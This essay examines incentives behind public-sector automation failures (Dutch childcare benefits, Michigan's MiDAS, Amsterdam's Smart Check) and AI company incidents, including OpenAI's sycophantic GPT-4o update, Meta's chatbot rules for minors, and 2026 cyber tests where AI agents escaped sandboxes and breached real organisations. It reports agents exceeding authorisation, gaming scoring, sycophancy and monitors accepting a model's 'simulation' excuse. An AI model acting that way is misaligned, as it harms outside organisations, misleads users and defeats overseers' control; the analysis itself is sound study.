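The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs through an allowance that the tax authority administers. When parliament created the system in 2005, it left out a hardship clause that would have allowed exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet reasoned that the tax authority had so many payments to make that it should operate like a machine. For years, the authority paid first and checked later, sometimes five years later.

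In 2013, the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to claim Dutch benefits other than childcare benefits, and politicians demanded tougher action against fraud. The tax authority's benefits department received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recoup that sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, found that managers ran the department on this basis until 2019. In late 2018, they moved staff from handling parents' objections to checking claims to meet the target. On her second day, a new director had to postpone decisions on 1,950 objections by six weeks.

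This is the multitask problem that Holmström and Milgrom described. There is unusually direct evidence that checking claims and deciding objections competed for the same people's time. Checking claims brought in money that counted towards the target, but deciding an objection fairly might mean giving money back.

### All or nothing

If a parent had left out a signature or had not paid her full share of the childcare bill, the authority reclaimed the allowance for the entire year. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered €9,000 and the parent paid only €700 of the remaining €1,000. Under this all-or-nothing rule she owed €9,000, which she had already spent on childcare. Tax officials proposed in 2014 to reclaim only the unpaid contribution, here €300. Poorer families received larger allowances, so they generally faced the largest debts. If officials decided that a parent had acted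 with malice or gross negligence, she had to repay everything within 24 months and could lose her car or home.

The law did not clearly require this strict approach. In 2009, the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, advised that the authority could reduce an allowance instead of cancelling it and should judge each case on its merits. He considered the strict approach only "arguable". The authority chose it anyway and successfully defended it before the Council of State, the highest administrative court.

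The court's deference then made the policy harder to change. In 2012, Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, wanted some parents to pay only their missing contributions. After the Council of State upheld full repayment that December, his officials told him he no longer had a legal alternative, and he accepted this. The tax authority had chosen the policy itself but now believed it had to follow it. The government did not decide to abandon the policy until October 2019. The Council of State later apologised for having taken "a strict line for too long", according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021).

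Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged the childcare. One manager assumed, without supporting figures, that 80% of such an agency's clients were "bad" and 20% "good". In April 2014, officials decided to stop payments to about 302 families. They did not inspect the agency's records until late May, and investigators then found no evidence of fraud there.

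### What the risk model did

The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model, trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications, to select new ones for manual checks. People often blame an algorithm for the scandal, but the software only had this narrower role. In 2020, the Dutch data protection regulator found that the authority's use of applicants' nationality had been discriminatory.

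The model influenced which families officials checked, but the stops on whole groups did not come from it, and the all-or-nothing rule determined how much a family lost. If the model had not used nationality, it would have selected different families, but any of them could still have lost a full year's allowance over a missing signature. It is unclear how many victims first came under suspicion because of the model, partly because the 2020 inquiry's terms of reference excluded risk profiles.

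A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), found that the cabinet, parliament and courts had all failed. It concluded that agencies had an incentive to look for fraud "even where none existed" because they needed to earn back the cost of checks. It also criticised members of parliament and journalists for demanding toughness. Many parents were still waiting for effective compensation when the report appeared, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). The NL Times (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that 20,000 parents had received compensation by mistake.

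### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Until August 2015, MiDAS could find people guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. It flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and when the state reviewed some of them, it concluded that 93% of those fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Government Technology reported that the agency acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people.

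Employees had played some part in another 28,000 cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives results for the first 14,454 that the agency reviewed, of which it reversed 6,872 (47.5%). The error rate was therefore very high even when employees were involved. Their involvement may have prevented some errors, but the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways.

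In 72% of these reversals, the agency had made much the same mistake as Robodebt by averaging a person's wages over a quarter, so someone who lost a job halfway through appeared to have been working while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Michigan treated these people as dishonest as well as overpaid, and state law allowed penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits. Someone wrongly accused of claiming $5,000 could owe $25,000 in repayment and penalties. Innocent people were fined tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), and the state's auditor found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

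The agency ended fully automatic findings in August 2015. Bridge Michigan reported that the state agreed to broad reforms in 2017 but did not pay compensation until the autumn of 2022. These reviews establish how often the agency was wrong and one of the main reasons why. They are much weaker evidence of what its managers hoped to gain, because they were meant to correct cases rather than to find out why the agency chose to automate.

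### Why Amsterdam could stop

Amsterdam set out to avoid another scandal when it developed Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city trained it on past cases, using 15 pieces of information about each applicant. The city said the model chose cases for investigation better than its staff did, and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic it examined, including age and nationality.

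Those claims did not hold up in a trial on real applications. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and data on its results. According to their project summary on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, the city found bias in early tests and revised the model, but some biases, including one against women, remained in the live trial. According to *MIT Technology Review*, the city also found that the system was still not effective, and abandoned it.

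Whether software learned from data or followed fixed rules does not separate the failures from the system that the city stopped in time.

| System | Type | What it determined |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rules | Whether a person owed money, and how much |
| Dutch risk model | Machine learning | Which applications officials checked |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | Whether a person had committed fraud |
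| Smart Check | Machine learning | Which applications staff should investigate |

The classification of MiDAS is based on the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's (2023) description of it as software that could handle only the kinds of case it was programmed to handle. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule is not in the table because it was a policy that officials could have applied without a computer.

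The way Amsterdam organised its trial probably mattered more. The city had said it would decide after the trial whether the new method was better for residents, so abandoning the model was always a possible result. Australia, by contrast, had already included Robodebt's savings in its budget, and Human Services went from contacting about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week without properly evaluating its earlier trials. Amsterdam also measured bias while the model was in use, which revealed problems that remained after the tests on past cases. Because the model only suggested whom to investigate, the city could switch it off without having to refund thousands of debts.

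The earlier scandal had also changed the political incentives. *Trouw*'s account, *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*, describes a city determined not to repeat the national government's mistakes. Officials who knew how the childcare affair had ended had good reason to fear a biased system more than a failed project. A single case cannot show which of these conditions was decisive. Stopping the project also did not make the process fair, since the city's earlier analysis had found that its existing method treated most groups less equally than the model did.

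### What inquiries can establish

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. Direct testimony about what had happened was often lacking, so the commission relied heavily on emails and briefing papers written at the time to put events in order. The change between the February briefing and the March proposal is better evidence of motive than officials' recollections eight years later. Similarly, the Dutch committee could show that officials had decided to stop 302 families' payments before inspecting the agency's records.

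Such evidence can also lead to specific changes in incentives. The Royal Commission recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs legislation and go to Cabinet with any legal advice on the question. Under that rule, officials could not have kept the savings in the 2015 proposal just by leaving out the lawyers' objection.

Politics affects what inquiries examine. A newly elected Australian government set up the Royal Commission to examine its opponents' record. This affects which failures receive this much attention, though it does not make the findings wrong. In the Netherlands, the first committee's task did not include the role of the House of Representatives itself, although the second committee criticised the House severely.

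A more basic weakness is that governments hold inquiries only after something has gone badly wrong. Robodebt and the Dutch checks both had targets for bringing in money. If 90 of every 100 well-run benefit programmes had similar targets, finding them in both failures would reveal little about how dangerous they are. The documents are strong evidence that the targets influenced these particular decisions, but estimating the risk elsewhere would require examining programmes that nobody has complained about.

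## Case reports from AI companies

AI companies rarely face an inquiry that can demand their emails, so outsiders learn about their decisions mostly from the companies' own reports, leaked documents and court filings. These sources give fairly detailed accounts of three episodes: a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, Meta's rules for chatbots that talk to children, and safety tests in which AI models broke into real organisations' computers.

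### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with a combination of reward signals, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

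An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.1 to 6.2. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5. A change in the weights can therefore favor flattery even if nobody wants it to.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the experts who test each model by hand said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released it.

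Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that by April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. Four employees said that users who tried the new version of ChatGPT were more likely to return daily. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

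The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but in that case OpenAI's review process missed a concern that its own specialists were already discussing.

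Users complained immediately. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described this version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was the previous update, from March, and was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because that would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

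OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. In the fuller account, OpenAI admitted that releasing the update had been "the wrong call". The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to manual testing, and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the figures looked good. It could have had a sycophancy test earlier, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

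The commercial pressure continued after these changes. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating, and outside researchers found it safer. According to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

The April model was misaligned in the sense used here, because OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy. But the model had learned the behavior OpenAI rewarded, and OpenAI also chose the tests and decided to release it, so the company bears most of the responsibility. We have good evidence of the incentive and the decision, but much less of the damage. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, and some of these crises led to lawsuits. But those cases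 cover a much longer period than the few days the April version was available, and we can't tell from them how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

OpenAI's model broke the company's guidelines, but Meta's guidelines permitted what its chatbots did. In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what behaviour to accept when building and training the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, although they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters report, says that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief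 ethicist, had approved the document.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company should never have allowed such conversations. He said the examples contradicted its policies, which it had enforced inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised and declined to release the new version.

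Stone's reply is hard to reconcile with the approvals. Several departments may have carelessly signed a long document without reading it closely, or they may have read the passages and accepted them. Meta knowingly accepted the risk only if they had read the passages, and the document alone doesn't show whether they did.

Meta's chatbot rules do not state a commercial aim either. *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* offers a journalist's interpretation that Meta may have wanted to use its AI companions to profit from what its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called the "loneliness epidemic".

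More direct evidence appeared in January 2026, when internal Meta documents became public in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the documents indicate that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions after safety staff warned that the companions could engage in sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that he opposed explicit conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. Part of the evidence is an exchange in which one unnamed employee told another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls". The exchange is good evidence of a dispute inside Meta, but only second-hand evidence of Zuckerberg's reasons. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic'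 AI Chatbots Online* reports that the attorney general's office alleges Meta put product expansion and engagement ahead of safety.

After the Reuters report, US senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta had not revised the rules until they became public. Meta actually acted shortly before publication, when it received Reuters' questions, but this still supports his point that outside attention prompted the change. Meta later added new rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

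The model contributed very little to the problem in this case, because the written standard allowed a chatbot to flirt with a child. Retraining the model to follow the standard more faithfully would not have helped. The document does not show how often such conversations took place.

### How OpenAI missed the warnings

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can break into computer systems, to learn what safeguards it needs. They usually run these tests without the safeguards that customers' versions have, in an environment that should be cut off from the internet. In 2026, models from four developers reached the internet during such tests and gained access to real organisations' systems.

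In the best-documented case, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July. The table combines information from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
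|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff decided not to stop the tests |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an internal service to fail | The security team rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
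| 8–13 July | Agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–21 July | An internal alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and the public |

OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original and received a high reward.

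Once OpenAI had traced the breach to its own models, it told Hugging Face within about a day. It took longer to report an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of that incident in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

### One contractor and several developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it informed two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, but it could not reach the third. It published its findings on 30 July.

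The tests had run in environments built by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for several developers. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Like Uber, which had video of its test drivers, Anthropic had the records but had not examined them closely enough. A search found the incidents within a day, so they had probably gone unnoticed mainly because nobody had made searching for them a priority.

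Meta's case became public through a leak. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported it in The Information, and Meta then confirmed it, according to Fortune (2026). Meta attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). An unnamed person told Mann that the model had also changed the other company's internal systems. Huo's NPR report, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026), described Meta's statement as brief and vague.

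Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to a news report that Willison (2026) quotes. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also links Irregular to an OpenAI incident. OpenAI describes the tests behind the Hugging Face breach as internal and does not mention Irregular, so Semafor may have meant a different incident.

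Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was unintentionally available in a few tests, and says that the company has fixed the problems and taken steps to notify those affected. Hiring such a company can give developers more varied tests than they could build alone and an outside view of their models. But when several developers rely on the same supplier, they can all be exposed to the same kind of mistake. Each developer could have checked whether the test environment was cut off from the internet. Anthropic accepted this and said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone.

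The tests endangered organisations that had no part in them and no way to find out how the developers ran them. But the tests also benefit outsiders, because a developer that skipped them would know less about how dangerous its model was. The sensible response is to contain the tests better, which takes time and money. OpenAI said in its first public statement that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026). Better containment therefore slowed research, at least after the breach, but there is no direct evidence that the on-call staff let the tests continue in June to save time.

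### What the models contributed

At OpenAI, some agents wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was probably outside their task and then did it anyway, while others refused to take part. OpenAI had not authorised any of them to leave the test environment.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, on the grounds that the models believed everything they could reach was part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. It now concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their task.

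The main evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model partway through an incident and changed what the model saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model Anthropic was most worried about, behaved much the same when the evidence that it was on the real internet became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had been encouraged that its newest model stopped an attack once it realised that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran that incident, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

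Either a sealed environment or a sufficiently cautious model would alone have prevented the Anthropic incidents, so it would be a mistake to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time. The environment was the same, so the difference came from the models. A model's setup also matters. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

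OpenAI's training rewards may have strengthened the behaviour that led to the breach, so part of what looks like the model's contribution may have begun as an organisational failure. Anthropic looked for a similar cause in its own training but found no definite one.

Both companies have since changed how they run tests. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a very serious alert was false. It also paused some training while it added safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. But some of Anthropic's other new monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

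### Disclosure, leaks and hindsight

OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the Hugging Face breach, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July. The groups received about 1,300 transcripts and published 91 pages on how the agents behaved. Their review did not cover the warnings that staff missed in May and June, so the public record of the company's own mistakes depends mainly on what OpenAI chose to report. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, covering transcripts from other periods and allowing employees to share confidential information.

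Europe's reporting rules might not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI never intended to release that model.

Early disclosure helps those affected but is more likely to be wrong. OpenAI's first statement said its models had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions. METR and Redwood later found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Anthropic's July account missed a fourth incident, which took place in January but which the company did not discover until August. The revision was embarrassing, but it also gave readers more reason to trust the later account. If critics treated every correction as proof of dishonesty, companies would have a reason to publish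 later and say less.

Leaks and lawsuits reveal things a company wanted to keep private, but they are selective too. New Mexico's attorney general had a strong incentive to quote the messages that made Meta look worst. The full set of messages might show that managers had sound objections to the safety team's proposals, or it might strengthen the case against the managers.

Hindsight can make warnings look clearer than they were. The alert of 27 June stands out because of what happened two weeks later, and judging the staff who dismissed it would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. The same caution applies to the testers' sense that the GPT-4o update felt off. Hindsight can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.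 But OpenAI had already improved that monitoring using what the investigation found, so the result is little evidence of whether the monitors would catch a different kind of misconduct.

The number of known incidents depends on which companies looked for them. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had published. After missing the January incident, Anthropic expanded its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. A developer that never searched its records would have nothing to report, so a short list of disclosed incidents is poor evidence of careful testing.

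## Company charters and safety promises under commercial pressure

Pausing a training run or searching months of test records takes time that a competitor can use. OpenAI and Anthropic gave themselves unusual legal structures partly so that they could accept such delays. Both have also published safety frameworks, policies that state which dangers they test for and what they will do when they find them. In 2026, several developers delayed models or stopped training, but it is unclear how much their charters and promises influenced those decisions.

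### What directors owe and who can enforce it

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive. Directors must act with care and put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. Courts rarely second-guess routine decisions, so a board can spend heavily on safety if it plausibly expects the company to benefit in the long run.

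The duty to shareholders is stricter when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Elon Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run it.

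Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October to register its shares for sale, gives that benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

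Very few people can enforce this balance. In Delaware, shareholders can sue over it only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on an exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares. A charity could afford that, but people who own no shares cannot sue on this ground, even if the company's AI harms them. Courts will also accept almost any balance if the directors who chose it were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would approve it. The law therefore protects directors who give up profit for safety but does little to make them do so.

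A non-profit has no shareholders to enforce its charitable purpose, but state attorneys general can take it to court if it abandons that purpose. This became important at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's changes of form

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit. It soon needed more money than donors would give, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns. Someone who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to increase investors' profits.

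In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, OpenAI's main investor Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff with valuable equity all pressed for his return. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

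The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not run OpenAI without its staff. The episode is good evidence that legal control can fail in practice. It is weaker evidence that commercial interests overrode safety, because safety was reportedly only part of the board's reason for dismissing him. Employees may also have threatened to leave out of loyalty to Altman or anger at a board that had explained very little.

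OpenAI later planned to free its business from the non-profit's control, but gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the conditions on which she had agreed not to object:

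- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints and removes the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards and can stop the release of a model.

The condition on safety decisions is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, because it leaves no competing interests to balance. But someone must still decide to use these powers. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, noted that Altman had chosen the current board and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. He added that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the terms should the structure make it hard to sell shares to the public.

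Musk sued OpenAI, claiming that it had betrayed its founding purpose. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them, but a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. Now that Musk has lost, the attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to hold OpenAI to its mission.

### When guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that people who guard a company's mission can go too far in defending it, although critics usually expect them to give in to investors. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever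 lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. They acknowledge that two cases are a small basis for a general rule. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if its board had done nothing in 2023. Still, the two cases suggest that the power to overrule investors is of limited use if using it wrecks the company.

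### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, designed a more complicated arrangement centred on the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this is a purpose trust, which five trustees manage to achieve an aim, rather than to hold property for particular people as most trusts do. The trust began with the right to choose one of Anthropic's five directors, and that number was set to rise to three. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, as a trustee.

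The seven founders also hold power through a company they own, Founder LLC, whose single share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote every other shareholder on those matters.

The filing's cover says the trust generally elects a majority of the board. The Associated Press report is more qualified about the seven seats.

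| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | Nobody |
| 3 | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes | Nobody |
| 1 | The trust nominates | The board's nominating committee |

Suppose the trustees want to delay a model and the founders want to release it. The trust can replace its own three directors with people who favour delay, and the founders can replace the three that shareholders elect with people who favour release. The decision then depends on the seventh director. The trust cannot appoint or remove that director without the nominating committee, which the AP expects the founders to control.

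Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires an independent nominating committee but exempts companies that one holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. It used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. The trust's formal power thus helped the founders gain a say in who fills the board seat that could decide a dispute.

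NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, except through the directors. Others may be able to overrule the trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could abolish it and remove its directors. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and think it makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who can lose their positions will not go too far. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post published before Anthropic released the full terms, argued from the same fact that the trust might be unable to do anything shareholders disliked.

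The new terms seem to give this power to insiders. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

The founders would not necessarily choose profit, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But each held between 241 and 245 million shares and options in September 2026, worth about $20 billion at the listing price, so each would still have about $4 billion after keeping the pledge. Anthropic's safety depends more on the judgement of seven wealthy founders than a description of the independent trust would suggest.

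### What Anthropic told investors

In a draft of the filing, Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also said it might delay or abandon opportunities in order to serve its public purpose. Such warnings are legally useful because investors who have read them will find it harder to complain later. They give Anthropic room to sacrifice profit but do not commit it to doing so.

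Other parts of the filing are less reassuring. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. The company says it will not slow development alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its initial range, and raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Chief executive Dario Amodei promised that day to take as long as necessary over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure".

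Anthropic's spending commitments put it under considerable commercial pressure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at the same rate, so those payments would take all of it. Anthropic is in no immediate danger, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing. But it planned these purchases expecting to keep growing quickly, and long delays would make them harder to afford.

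### The amoral drift argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the process by which a company can abandon ethical conduct even if its shareholders value it. Suppose a clean company's shares are worth $100, and a bidder who plans to run it in a dirtier, more profitable way offers $110. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. He would give up $5,000 to keep the company clean if the choice were his, but his shares have only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome. He therefore values his influence over the outcome at 50 cents and sells for the $1,000 gain. If the others reason the same way, the bid succeeds even though all of them would have preferred it to fail. Directors who foresee this run the company in the dirtier way themselves.

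The founders' 50.1% protects Anthropic from such a bid. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts that "superstakeholders", rather than shareholders' votes, will cause OpenAI and Anthropic to drift towards profit. Superstakeholders are people and companies that an AI developer depends on and that also have a large stake in its future profits, mainly employees with shares and the technology companies that supply computing power. At OpenAI in 2023, they won without any votes by threatening to leave.

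Anthropic's listing did not remove this kind of pressure. Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of its shares, and Alphabet, Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC together bought another $26 billion. Many of these partners have no general voting rights, but Anthropic needs what they sell. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, so a delay that lowers the share price now visibly costs them money. If Mowshowitz is right about who can overrule the trust, these employees also hold part of that power.

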